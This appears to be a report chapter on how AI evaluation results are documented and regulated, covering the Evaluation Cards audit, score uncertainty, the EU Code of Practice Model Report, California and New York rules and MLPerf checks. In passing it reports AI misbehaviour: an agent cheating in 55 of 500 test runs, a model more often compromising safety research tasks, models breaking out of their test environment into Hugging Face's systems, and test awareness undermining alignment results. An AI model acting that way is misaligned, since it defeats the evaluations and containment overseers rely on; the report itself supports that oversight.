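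STREAM, a 2025 standard for reporting chemical and biological tests in model reports, covers what a test measures, how developers ran it and how the results informed their decisions. It gives guidance on what to write but does not define a file format, so a report that follows it closely may still not be machine-readable. In a comparison of 16 reporting tools and formats, Reuel and colleagues list STREAM as a partial reporting framework, with no format for data from individual runs and no tool for monitoring what developers publish.

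### From benchmark family to metric

Reuel and colleagues' proposal, Evaluation Cards, combines existing data into a page for each model and benchmark. It takes results from Every Eval Ever, benchmark descriptions from the Auto-BenchmarkCards project, and facts about models from public catalogs. Software then merges different names for the same model or benchmark.

To decide what a report should contain, the team screened 748 papers and kept 52. Two reviewers extracted 730 recommendations from these, which the team sorted into five stages: design, preparation, execution, later maintenance and publication. The abstract mentions 10 interviews with potential users, but the body describes 12. Twelve is probably correct, because the paper labels the participants T1 to T7 and P1 to P5.

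Evaluation Cards gives every score a path with up to five levels. The example is GPT-5's score of 0.994 "on MATH", mentioned earlier.

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A collection that presents several benchmarks together, if there is one | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One dataset with a scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | Part of the benchmark | Advanced math |
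| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

The last level can change which model comes first. Anthropic's November table has two results for AA-Briefcase, a test of office work. Claude Fable 5.2 beats Claude Opus 5.5 by 66.1% to 61.2% when graders use a rubric, a list of scoring criteria, but loses by 1785 to 1800 on Elo, a rating calculated from head-to-head comparisons. A database that stored only the model, benchmark and score could contain both results without showing that they came from different scoring methods.

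The split level would also help with CyScenarioBench, but only if someone entered each company's tasks as a separate split. Software can't detect that the tasks were different when the benchmark names are identical.

### Four signals

Evaluation Cards calculates four signals from these data.

| Signal | What the software checks | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Temperature and maximum tokens; for agents, also the harness, plan and limits | Ignores random seeds and hardware |
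| Completeness | How much of a 28-field description the benchmark has | Measures how much people documented, not how good the test is |
| Provenance | Whether the result is first-party or third-party, and the benchmark's known risks | Relies on labels that contributors supply |
| Comparability | Whether scores differ by more than 5% between setups or organizations | Ignores sampling error |

The reproducibility check is a poor fit for some tests. Temperature and the token limit had no effect on LLaMA's MMLU scores from the Berkeley and EleutherAI harnesses, because neither harness had the model generate text. The check would flag a record that lacked those settings but accept one that included them and left out the harness, even though the harness caused the difference in scores.

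Reasoning effort isn't one of the two basic settings either, although it changed GPT-6 Astra's score by up to 45 points on the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup. Anthropic's November table gives the effort level for every score, directly or through a general note, but the basic check wouldn't count this.

The site presents the signals in two ways. Research mode lists missing fields and differences between setups. Summary mode, the default, puts the same information into plain sentences for policymakers and other nonspecialists. If the prompt settings are missing, readers see a sentence saying that nobody documented how the model was prompted. That wording goes too far, because the settings could be documented somewhere outside the site's data. "We did not find this setting" would be more accurate, which matters most for readers who won't check the original source.

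Reuel and colleagues chose not to give grades or pass marks. One interviewee called the time saved "huge", and another preferred the cards to other ways of reviewing results, but the team has not yet done a systematic usability study.

### What the audit found

The team applied the signals to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, from 30 organizations. English-language benchmarks and the largest models are overrepresented.

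| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| How many combinations of model, benchmark and metric lack a basic setting? | 48,698 of 50,461 (96.5%) |
| How many lack a token limit? | 95.6% |
| How many lack a temperature? | 93.9% |
| How many settings fields do developers fill in, where both sides report? | 0.0%, on 180 pairs of model and benchmark |
| How many do third parties fill in on the same pairs? | 16.6% |
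| How complete is the median benchmark's documentation? | 10.7% |
| How many pairs of model and benchmark does only one party report? | 98.2% of 49,865 |

For agent benchmarks, the fields for the evaluation plan and limits were empty in every case.

The median benchmark had 10.7% of the 28 fields filled in, the equivalent of three fields. The score and its type were always filled in, so that leaves the equivalent of one other field. The fields for a link to a preregistered plan and for whether the benchmark is still in use were always empty.

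The median is low partly because most of the benchmarks had no description to import. Only 211 of the 635 had a matching record from Auto-BenchmarkCards, which supplies much of the documentation. The other 424 are two-thirds of the total, so the median almost certainly falls among them. It is therefore a poor guide to how well benchmark creators document their work. The median for the 211 matched benchmarks would be more informative.

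### Are the settings missing or uncollected?

The gap between developers and third parties may also reflect how their results reached the database. It can't come from developers choosing different benchmarks or models, because both groups reported results for the same 180 model-benchmark pairs. When an independent evaluator runs HELM or Inspect, a converter automatically copies the temperature from the log. A developer's score is more likely to come from an announcement or a leaderboard, with the settings in a footnote or a PDF that nobody transcribed.

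The 0.0% therefore shows only that developers' settings don't reach the database, not that developers never publish them. A platform that also extracted settings from system cards might fill many of the fields. Reuel and colleagues describe the gaps as properties of the public record that would appear on any platform using the same sources, but this may hold only for platforms that collect the data in the same way.

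A researcher could test this by checking the developer's original document by hand for each of the 180 pairs, looking for the temperature and token limit. If most documents included them, the remedy would be better extraction or a data file published with each card. If few did, the criticism of developers would be much stronger. The researcher would also need a separate category for settings that don't apply, since some reasoning models don't let users choose a temperature.

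A setting on page 240 of a PDF is public, but a program that compares thousands of results can't use it. Developers aren't the only ones who report incompletely. Third parties left five of every six fields empty, even though many had automatic logs.

### Two rates of disagreement

The audit gives two rates of disagreement between organizations, each with a different denominator. Scores differ by more than the 5% threshold in 7.2% of the pairs that several parties reported, and in 51.9% of what the paper calls multi-organization metric groups.

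The first covers the 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs that more than one party reported. That is about 900 pairs, and 7.2% of them is about 65. The second covers 181 groups, each with results from at least two organizations for the same model, benchmark, and metric. Of these groups, 94 exceed the threshold.

A pair can be included in the first denominator even if no two of its scores are comparable. For example, one organization might report accuracy on a full benchmark, while another reports the share of problems solved within five attempts on one split. The software can't find a disagreement between these scores, so the pair seems to count as having none. A pair can also contain several metric groups, which would explain why there are more diverging groups than diverging pairs.

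51.9% is the better figure for how often two organizations agree when they measure the same thing. It should not be applied to the whole collection, because the 181 groups are a tiny and probably unusual part of it. People may be more likely to rerun a test when they already doubt the published score.

### What a five-point gap means

The comparability signal uses the same threshold for every benchmark, but chance produces much larger gaps on small benchmarks. Suppose that two organizations test the 80% model with identical settings and one answer per item. They use the same items, so only the randomness of the answers matters. With the U-shaped pattern of difficulty, the standard error of the gap is

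SE (gap) = √( 2 × 0.08 / n )

where 0.08 is the average variance within items. Taking the threshold as five percentage points, the chance of a false alarm is:

| Number of items | Benchmark of that size | Chance of a gap above five points |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | A short mathematics contest | About 49% |
| 89 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | About 23% |
| 198 | GPQA-Diamond | About 9% |
| 500 | SWE-bench Verified | About 0.4% |
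| 14,042 | MMLU | Practically zero |

Chance could explain disagreement in half of the 181 groups only if a typical benchmark had about 30 items and each organization ran it once. Many of the 94 gaps therefore probably come from real differences in prompts, harnesses or model versions. The audit can't show which gaps these are, because a six-point gap is much stronger evidence of a real difference on a benchmark with 14,042 items than on one with 30.

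The threshold also misses real differences. On MMLU, a three-point gap between two runs would be about nine times its standard error, but the software wouldn't flag it. A better rule would flag any gap larger than 1.96 times its standard error. Computing that standard error requires at least the number of items and the number of answers per item, as well as the within-item variance, which has to come from repeated runs or an assumption like the one above. Where the counts are missing, the software could show the gap and leave it unclassified.

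### First-party and third-party results

For most results in the collection, one outside party reported the result and nobody else repeated it. The 98.2% is therefore not the share of results for which readers have only the developer's word. Results that only the developer reported were most common on agentic benchmarks, at 15.1%, and general ones, at 12.5%. They made up 0.8% of results on safety benchmarks.

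The safety figure covers public benchmarks, which anyone can run, but not tests such as OpenAI's simulation on internal Codex tasks or Anthropic's biology exercise, which outsiders can't repeat without the company's help. Access to the models is also limited. Mythos 5.2 is available only to vetted organizations, and OpenAI measured GPT-6 Astra's best cybersecurity scores without the safeguards in the version its customers use. Independent results on the most dangerous capabilities are therefore likely to come from groups with special access, such as UK AISI.

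The labels can also be wrong. Digital Applied notes that Anthropic's June card takes competitors' scores from the competitors' own cards. A program might label these scores as third-party, as it might with the scores that LLM Stats copies. Two organizations would then appear to agree perfectly, although only one had run the test.

An independent evaluator can add information that the developer leaves out. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports a score of 65 on its Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests, along with 275 million output tokens, an average of 44.1 minutes per task and a cost of $26.54 per task. Anthropic's product page lists the price per token, which isn't enough to work out the cost of a task. The label "Max, Default Fallback" identifies the reasoning effort and, apparently, what happened when safeguards blocked a request.

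Third-party results aren't necessarily more accurate than the developer's. An outside evaluator may use a setup that handicaps the model or a faulty host, a problem Epoch AI found among the hosts it tested. The developer knows the intended settings but also has the strongest reason to choose flattering ones. Having results from both, with full settings, is more useful than having either alone, but fewer than 0.4% of the audited pairs have results from both, whether or not the settings are reported.

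### Prose and structured data

Developers have good reasons to write long reports. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 calls the results of one influence test inconclusive because the test was saturated, meaning that models already scored too close to the maximum for it to measure further progress. A field with a high score and a narrow interval would make those results look conclusive. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card discusses how a model's awareness that it is being tested limits what the alignment results can show, a problem that no standard error accounts for.

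Prose can also obscure bad results. Simula cites a UK AISI finding in the June card that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic disclosed this, but under a headline the Simula researchers consider reassuring. They found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. A table with one row per test would give declines the same prominence as improvements, and would show whether "seven times" meant a rise from 1% to 7% or from 0.01% to 0.07%.

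Numbers in prose are easy to change by accident. The Filipino version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra announcement gives the ARC-AGI-3 score as 99%, while the Japanese version gives 99.9%. Reuel and colleagues put the size of their collection at 101,843 results in one part of their paper and 101,955 in another. Neither difference matters much, but a program collecting these figures would have to treat them as conflicting reports.

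Developers correct their cards after releasing them. Two days after its release, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 had a dated list of changes. One corrected the reported effort level at which the model did best on the Vending-Bench benchmark from "max" to "high", and another replaced "Mythos" with "Fable" on several figures. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview lists a new name for an internal version of a capability index, to distinguish it from the public leaderboard. OpenAI also lists dated changes to the GPT-6 Astra card.

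These lists are good practice, but they don't correct copies of the data. Anyone who recorded "max effort" on the first day still has the wrong setting, and a program can't easily identify the stored value to replace from a sentence in a changelog. A file with a fixed identifier for each result could mark the old entry as superseded, as Every Eval Ever's maintainers propose.

Developers don't have to choose between the two forms. A short file could hold the numbers and link to the pages that interpret them. For the bacteriophage scenario, part of it might be:

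```json
{"result_id": "bio-phage-01",
 "model": "Claude Mythos 5.2",
 "question": "Impossible within 16 hours without the model?",
 "n_participants": 16, "n_yes": 13,
 "interval": {"level": 0.95, "method": "Wilson",
   "lower": 0.57, "upper": 0.93, "allows_for_teams": false},
 "highest_feasibility_score": 3, "feasibility_scale_max": 10,
 "decision": "second biology threshold not reached",
 "decision_rule": null,
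 "interpretation": "system card, section 2.2",
 "supersedes": null}
```

The empty `decision_rule` field lets a program detect the problem Mowshowitz objected to. The link to section 2.2 matters just as much, because 13 out of 16 looks alarming without the low feasibility scores and the graders' comments. A developer could also generate the card's tables and announcements from the same file, so that a correction or translation would not create a second version of a score.

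Anthropic already has a place for such files in its "model-cards" GitHub repository, and it added a link to that repository to the Claude Opus 4.5 system card in December 2025. Publishing results there would take little extra work, since the company must already have the numbers in structured form to draw its charts. It would also let auditors tell whether a setting is missing because the developer never disclosed it or because the auditors' software failed to find it.

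## What regulators ask for: the EU Model Report and US rules

The EU requires providers of the most capable models to document their evaluations. California requires a published summary, and New York will require one from January 2027. None of these rules prescribes a structured format for the results, so a developer can comply with a PDF.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest model rules to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code for these models assumed that the rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security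 Chapter*, an online copy of the code.

Article 55 of the Act requires these providers to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists the other duties as risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity. Annex XI, which the Future of Life Institute also reproduces, lists what a provider must document, starting with a "detailed description of the evaluation strategies, including evaluation results". Neither provision specifies a protocol, a statistic or a file format.

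The details are in a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. The Commission will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the code, according to its *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Other providers have to explain how they comply by other means.

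### The Model Report

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires a Safety and Security Model Report for each model. The developer must give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time the model goes on the market. The AI Office can allow a delay of up to 15 business days if the developer files an interim report.

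| Subject | What the Model Report must contain |
|---|---|
| Results | "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks" |
| Method | The tasks, how the developer ran and scored them, and how it drew out the model's abilities |
| Comparisons | Scores against human baselines where applicable, and across model versions and test settings |
| Samples | "at least five, random samples of inputs and outputs" from each relevant evaluation |
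| Access | What access and resources internal and external testers had |
| Uncertainty | "explanations of uncertainties and assumptions about how the model would be used" |
| Decision | Why the risks are acceptable, with what safety margin, and what would undermine that conclusion |

This is far more than most published system cards contain. Because of the word "all", a developer must include the result of any relevant test it ran, even if it disliked that result. The code also requires developers to define measurable risk tiers in advance, including at least one that the model has not reached. This requirement would address Mowshowitz's complaint about the missing cut-off in Anthropic's biology test.

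The code's uncertainty requirement covers assumptions about how people will use the model, not the error in a test score. A developer could report a score of 80% on 500 items with no interval and still meet the wording of this part of the code. The safety margin must account for uncertainty in the risk assessment, but the code gives no method for calculating it.

The five samples help a reader understand what a test involves, but they are too few to check a score. For the agent that cheated in 55 of its 500 runs, five random transcripts would include no cheating about 56% of the time, and a reviewer would need 26 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. The AI Office can ask for a larger random sample, and developers must also include any transcripts that affect how they understand a risk.

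Developers must update the report when something undermines their reasons for accepting the risk, and normally at least every six months for their most capable models. Each update needs a version number, a date and a list of changes. Developers publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information from it. The most complete account of a model's tests may therefore be available only to the AI Office.

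### Appendix 3: three tests of a test

Appendix 3 of the code requires evaluations to have three qualities, which a glossary defines.

**Internal validity** means that results are "as accurate as scientifically possible in the evaluation setting". The glossary's examples include "large enough sample sizes", measures of statistical significance and power, repeated runs under different conditions, and keeping test data out of training.

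**External validity** means a result can serve as "a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". A developer might show this by describing how the test environment differs from the real world.

**Reproducibility** means that others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. Evidence could include a successful repetition by an independent group, or evaluation data and code shared securely with the AI Office.

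These examples cover most of the problems in the earlier cases, including those with LLaMA's harnesses and the contaminated tasks in SWE-bench Verified. But the glossary says developers "may" show validity in these ways, so no single item is compulsory. One developer could claim internal validity by reporting a clustered standard error, and another by describing how its staff read the transcripts.

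The appendix sets firmer requirements for elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Testers must be at least as skilled as the people who might realistically misuse the model, and must use the tools and scaffolds that the developer expects to be used in practice. They also need enough time, and the code suggests that 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. Independent external evaluators must also test the model, unless the developer cannot find qualified ones or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

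That last exception requires, among other things, that the new model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks all be equal to or lower than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The code doesn't define this margin, and the choice can greatly affect whether a model qualifies. Suppose a developer compares two equally capable models on ten independent benchmarks. With no allowance for error, the new model would score no higher on all ten about 0.1% of the time (0.5¹⁰). With an allowance of two standard errors, it would pass about 79% of the time.

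For two models scoring near 80%, two standard errors of the unpaired difference are about 5 points on a 500-item benchmark and 11 points on a 100-item one. A developer using this rule could therefore qualify more easily by choosing smaller benchmarks. The code guards against this by calling for a wide safety margin where measurement error is large, and few people would consider an 11-point difference negligible. But the AI Office can't judge the comparison without the number of items and, ideally, both models' scores on each item.

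### Templates, filing and signatures

The Commission has issued forms for several other documents:

| Document | Template | Does it cover evaluation results? |
|---|---|---|
| General technical documentation | Model Documentation Form | No, not the systemic-risk evaluations |
| Public summary of training content | Mandatory template | No |
| Serious incident report | Template from November 2025 | Only as part of an incident |
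| Model Report | None on the Commission's page about the code | The code lists the contents |

The European Commission (2025) states in the code's transparency chapter that the extra documentation for systemic-risk models belongs under the safety chapter. That keeps it out of the Model Documentation Form, which could have been a natural place for structured results. The AI Office receives the form only on request, as the Commission's *Model Documentation Form* explains. The training-content template, described in Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, shows that the Commission is willing to make a format compulsory. MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* reports that the Commission expects the incident template to make reports more consistent, and the same argument applies to test results.

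Developers must send Model Reports through the EU SEND platform, which protects the documents' confidentiality and confirms where they came from, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. This standardizes delivery but not content, so a developer could upload a PDF in which the score, harness and number of items appear on three different pages.

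The rules are stricter once the Commission opens a case. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets format and length requirements for a provider's written reply to preliminary findings. Article 14, in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), requires companies to sign documents they send digitally with a qualified electronic signature, which EU law ties to a verified identity. The Commission can treat a file as not received if it is unusable or its signature fails verification. The EU has no such detailed requirements for the evaluation results that a company is defending.

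### Enforcement since August 2026

The documentation duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

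The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers, says the office was very cooperative earlier but now expects companies to have their documents ready.

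The Commission can also evaluate a model itself instead of relying on those documents. It can demand access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and can ask for as much access as the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off any logging that would track the evaluation. This protects the test questions from leaking into future training data, but may leave the provider with no record of its own to compare with the Commission's findings. The provider could then challenge a result only if the Commission had kept complete logs.

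There is some political pressure to use these powers. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems from outside their test environment. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped lead its work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post.

### California and New York

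California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. When such a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

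The law sets no format and allows developers to put this information in a system card. They can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years. The law requires only a summary of the results, so a developer might comply by stating that a model stayed below a threshold, without giving the score or the number of items.

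New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, went further by requiring developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law, SB 53, and appear to drop the replication requirement. The act takes effect in January 2027. Its clearest difference from SB 53 is that developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days.

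| | EU code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation evidence | All relevant results, methods and samples | Summary of risk assessments and results | Similar to California |
| Main reader | AI Office | The public | The public |
| Structured format | None | None | None |
| Status in December 2026 | Enforceable since August | In force | Starts in January 2027 |

Californians can read what a developer files, but it may contain few numbers. The EU receives the numbers but keeps most of them confidential.

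### The White House Accord

US federal policy relies on voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Both deadlines follow from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed with companies in September.

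As Reuters describes them, neither deadline sets a format for evaluation results. The auditors could still affect reporting, because an auditor who has to confirm a test score needs the log, the settings and a list of other runs. The January standards could improve evaluation data more than the state laws do if they require companies to keep such records, but they will probably change little if they only require a safety team to approve each release.

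### Official guidance on running a test

NIST released a draft of AI 800-2 in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as voluntary guidance in three parts, on choosing benchmarks, running them, and analyzing and reporting the results. International guidance from July still cited the draft. AI 800-2 is separate from AI 800-3, the NIST report on error bars.

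Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes advice to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results", and supports the draft's recommendations to release transcripts and qualify claims. The Princeton researchers want NIST to treat transcripts as necessary for judging whether an agent is safe. In the transcripts they examined from a customer-service benchmark, the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds, which the accuracy score didn't reveal. They also want evaluators to state with each claim whether a person will supervise the agent, since 90% accuracy may be good enough for an assistant but far too low for an agent that works alone.

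The July document comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose members had published a shorter list of agreed practices in February, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

NAAIMES advises evaluators to divide a benchmark into three separate sets: two to five items for initial experiments, 70% to 80% of the items for tuning prompts and settings, and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. This keeps tuning separate from the final score but makes that score less precise. If the final score uses 25% of a 500-item benchmark, it is based on 125 items. For a model that scores 80%, the standard error doubles to 3.6 points and the interval widens to about 73% to 87%. NAAIMES notes that the percentages are only a rule of thumb, and for a benchmark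 this small, tuning on a different set of questions would be better.

Evaluators should also record every setting they tried, including those they discarded, and label each log as a debugging, development or final run. NAAIMES also recommends preregistration, which means agreeing on the methods and goals before collecting data.

The document explicitly excludes the interpretation of results. It also excludes tests of agents, of safeguards, of a model's tendency to misbehave, and of how much a model helps people carry out a task. Regulators depend heavily on these tests when they assess cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. The exclusions are reasonable for a first guide aimed at new evaluators, but a developer could follow the guidance perfectly and still have no agreed way to get from a score to a conclusion about risk.

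### The fields a regulator needs

Suppose the 500-item benchmark now tests whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. The developer has decided that a score of 85% or more would put the model in a higher risk tier, and reports 80%. A regulator has to decide whether the model is really below the threshold.

The ordinary interval runs from 76.5% to 83.5%, entirely below the 85% threshold. If the items come in clusters, as in the earlier example, the interval is 73.9% to 86.1%, which includes the threshold. The developer's conclusion therefore depends on whether the items are clustered, which readers can't tell from the headline score.

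A developer usually wants a high score on a benchmark, but a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities lets it avoid extra safeguards. With the same run-to-run variation as before, the lowest of ten runs would score about 78% on average. A weak test setup could lower the score much more. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3 in the two harnesses. ARC-AGI-3 isn't a safety test, but these scores would fall on opposite sides of an 85% threshold.

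A regulator would therefore need at least these fields:

| Field | What it lets a regulator check |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, with safeguards on or off | Whether the developer tested the model that it is releasing |
| Tester and access | Whether the tester was independent and could see enough, for example the hidden reasoning |
| Risk claim and decision rule | What the score is meant to support, and what result would have contradicted it |
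| Elicitation effort | Whether a more determined user could get a higher score |
| Uncertainty and its method | Whether the score is clearly on one side of the threshold |
| All runs, including failed and discarded ones | Whether the developer selected a convenient result |
| Dates of the test and the decision rule | Whether the model changed after the test, or the rule changed after the result |
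| Signature | Who takes responsibility, and whether anyone has altered the file since |

The code already calls for much of this in prose, including the model versions, the testers' access and the elicitation. It is least specific about statistical uncertainty and discarded runs. A developer could argue that "all results" doesn't cover every run, because an abandoned run never produced a result. A file format could settle this by requiring the number of runs started.

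With invented details, part of a regulator's record could look like this:

```json
{"model": {"version": "example-model-2026-10-12", "safeguards": "off"},
 "tester": {"name": "Example Evaluations", "independent": true,
   "access": ["API", "hidden reasoning"], "business_days": 20},
 "risk_claim": {
   "risk": "cyber offence", "claim": "below tier 2", "threshold": 0.85,
   "rule": "upper end of 95% interval is below threshold",
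   "rule_fixed_on": "2026-08-01", "rule_met": false},
 "score": 0.80, "n_items": 500,
 "uncertainty": {"method": "clustered by target system",
   "level": 0.95, "interval": [0.739, 0.861]},
 "elicitation": {"settings_tried": 14, "tuned_on": "separate items",
   "reasoning_effort": "maximum"},
 "runs": {"started": 12, "crashed": 2, "discarded": 9, "reported": 1,
   "reasons": "runs.csv"},
 "tested_on": "2026-10-20",
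 "signed_by": "Head of Evaluations", "signature": "<digital signature>"}
```

A program can detect from this record that the developer's own rule was not met, even though the score is 5 points below the threshold. It can also flag the nine discarded runs for a person to examine. There may be a good reason for discarding them, such as a bug in the scoring code, and the developer can explain it in the separate file.

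The signature deserves less trust than the other checks because it doesn't prove that the tests took place or that the list of runs is complete. It proves only that a particular person or company signed this exact file, so nobody can later alter the score or deny having submitted it. This adds accountability, since a signed false statement is easier to punish than an ambiguous sentence in a PDF.

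### Should the format be mandatory?

The usual argument for a mandatory format is that regulators can't read everything. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led drafting of the safety chapter had recommended 100 staff for the office's AI safety unit.

At the current scale, this argument is weaker than it sounds. If ten providers each filed two 300-page reports a year, that would be 6,000 pages, or about 170 per employee. But the drafters warn that hundreds of models could exceed the training threshold within a few years. Two hundred models with one 300-page report each would produce 60,000 pages, and few of the staff would have time to run their own tests.

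Comparison is a better argument for structured records, even with ten providers. An official who wants to know which developers tested for cyber risk with safeguards off, or whose scores rose between two versions by more than the error, would have to extract the answers from every report by hand. With structured records, a program could do this in seconds and recalculate the intervals. It could also reliably list what is missing, whereas the Evaluation Cards audit left doubt about whether the gaps were real.

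The strongest objection is early lock-in, because evaluation changes faster than law. A format designed in 2023 would probably have required a temperature and had no field for reasoning effort or for what an agent remembers between steps. The drafters suggested reviewing the code about every two years, but SWE-bench Verified became nearly saturated in less time than that. Even Every Eval Ever, whose maintainers can change its schema at any time, had 79 unresolved comments in July.

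The EU could reduce this problem by keeping the list of fields outside the law. It already does this for signatures and file transfer, where the Commission can publish and regularly update technical specifications. Version numbers would keep old reports valid under the rules that applied when developers filed them.

Developers might fill in every field and stop thinking about whether the test was any good. For Anthropic's biology exercise, a form with space only for the participants' answers would have left out the low feasibility scores and misled readers. This risk is a good reason to keep the written report alongside the file and to let developers leave a field blank if they explain why. It is a weaker reason to have no file, because developers can also be evasive in prose, which is harder to check.

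A structured file gathers a company's weaknesses in one place, so leaking it would do more damage than leaking a single chapter of a report. But developers already give the AI Office unredacted reports, and a structured format needn't make them disclose anything new. They could file a full record and publish a shorter one with the same identifier, so that outsiders could at least see which results exist.

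Some evaluation results are dangerous to publish. Sample outputs from a biological-weapons test could contain useful instructions, and a list of the exact tasks a model can complete would help an attacker decide where to begin. Removing the questions from a public file doesn't fully solve this if the item names are descriptive. For these tests, the public version may have to include only the model, the type of risk, the tester, the date and the decision. The code allows developers to withhold details whose release would weaken their safeguards, and any format should allow the same exception.

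A short set of required fields, perhaps the eight above, would bring most of the benefits without forcing every kind of test into the same structure. Smaller companies could file less, as the code already permits. Requiring these fields wouldn't necessarily take a new law, since the code's recitals recognize that signatories may be able to rely on international standards that cover the code's provisions. If a standards body adopted the fields, developers could use them voluntarily in their Model Reports, and the AI Office could learn which ones work before making any mandatory.

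## Automatic pass-or-fail checks: MLPerf and release gates

Structured records also make it possible to automate part of a decision with a gate, a rule that lets a model proceed or stops it based on evaluation results. The closest working precedent is MLPerf, a family of speed benchmarks for AI hardware from the industry consortium MLCommons. MLCommons publishes a company's official result only after a program has checked the files and rival companies have had a chance to object.

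The latest MLPerf training round came out on November 16, 2026. It covered language models, image generation, recommender systems and reinforcement learning, according to *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026).

### What MLPerf's programs check

MLPerf Training measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a given quality. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* sets the target for fine-tuning the model Llama 2 70B at a cross-entropy loss (a measure of prediction error) of 0.925. AMD's guide to reproducing its v6.0 result calls the same 0.925 a ROUGE-2 score, which measures how much two texts overlap. Because a higher ROUGE score is better but a higher loss is worse, a program that relied on AMD's wording would wrongly accept a loss of 1.2. A shared definition of the target prevents this mistake.

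Each run produces a log with timestamps, quality measurements and settings. Submitters must also take certain steps, such as clearing the system's cache before every run, since data left in memory could make the next run faster. MosaicML warns that its MLPerf logging tool doesn't clear the cache by default, and that users have to supply the command themselves to pass the compliance checker.

MLCommons' *MLPerf Logging* lists the programs involved:

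| Program | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Compliance checker | Whether the log follows the rules |
| System description checker | The file that describes the hardware and software |
| RCP checker | Whether training reached the target suspiciously fast |
| Package checker | The whole submission, by running the other three |

MLPerf's inference benchmarks measure how fast a system answers queries. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019) explains that, as another safeguard, the program that sends the queries can detect changes to its own source code.

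Training times vary from run to run, so MLPerf requires several runs of each benchmark. Dell's *MLPerf training introduction* lists the version 3.0 minimums as 3 runs for a large language model, 5 for image classification, 10 for speech recognition and 40 for medical image segmentation. MLCommons discards the fastest and slowest runs and averages the rest, so a result from three runs is the middle time. MLCommons estimates the remaining noise at very roughly ±2.5% for imaging benchmarks and ±5% for the others.

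A run can also be fast because it happened to need fewer epochs (passes through the training data). If the reference implementation needs ten epochs and a submitter's run needs nine with the same settings, MLCommons adjusts the time to what ten would have taken, so a 90-minute run would count as 100 minutes.

### What people check

The programs run first, and then submitters review each other's code and results, according to *MLPerf HPC* (2021). A version of MLPerf's submission rules from the v4.0 round includes a sample schedule with three weeks of review. Each company must review at least one other submission. To object, a reviewer cites the offending lines and the rule they break. If the submitter agrees, or the review committee upholds the objection, the issue gets the tag "fix_required".

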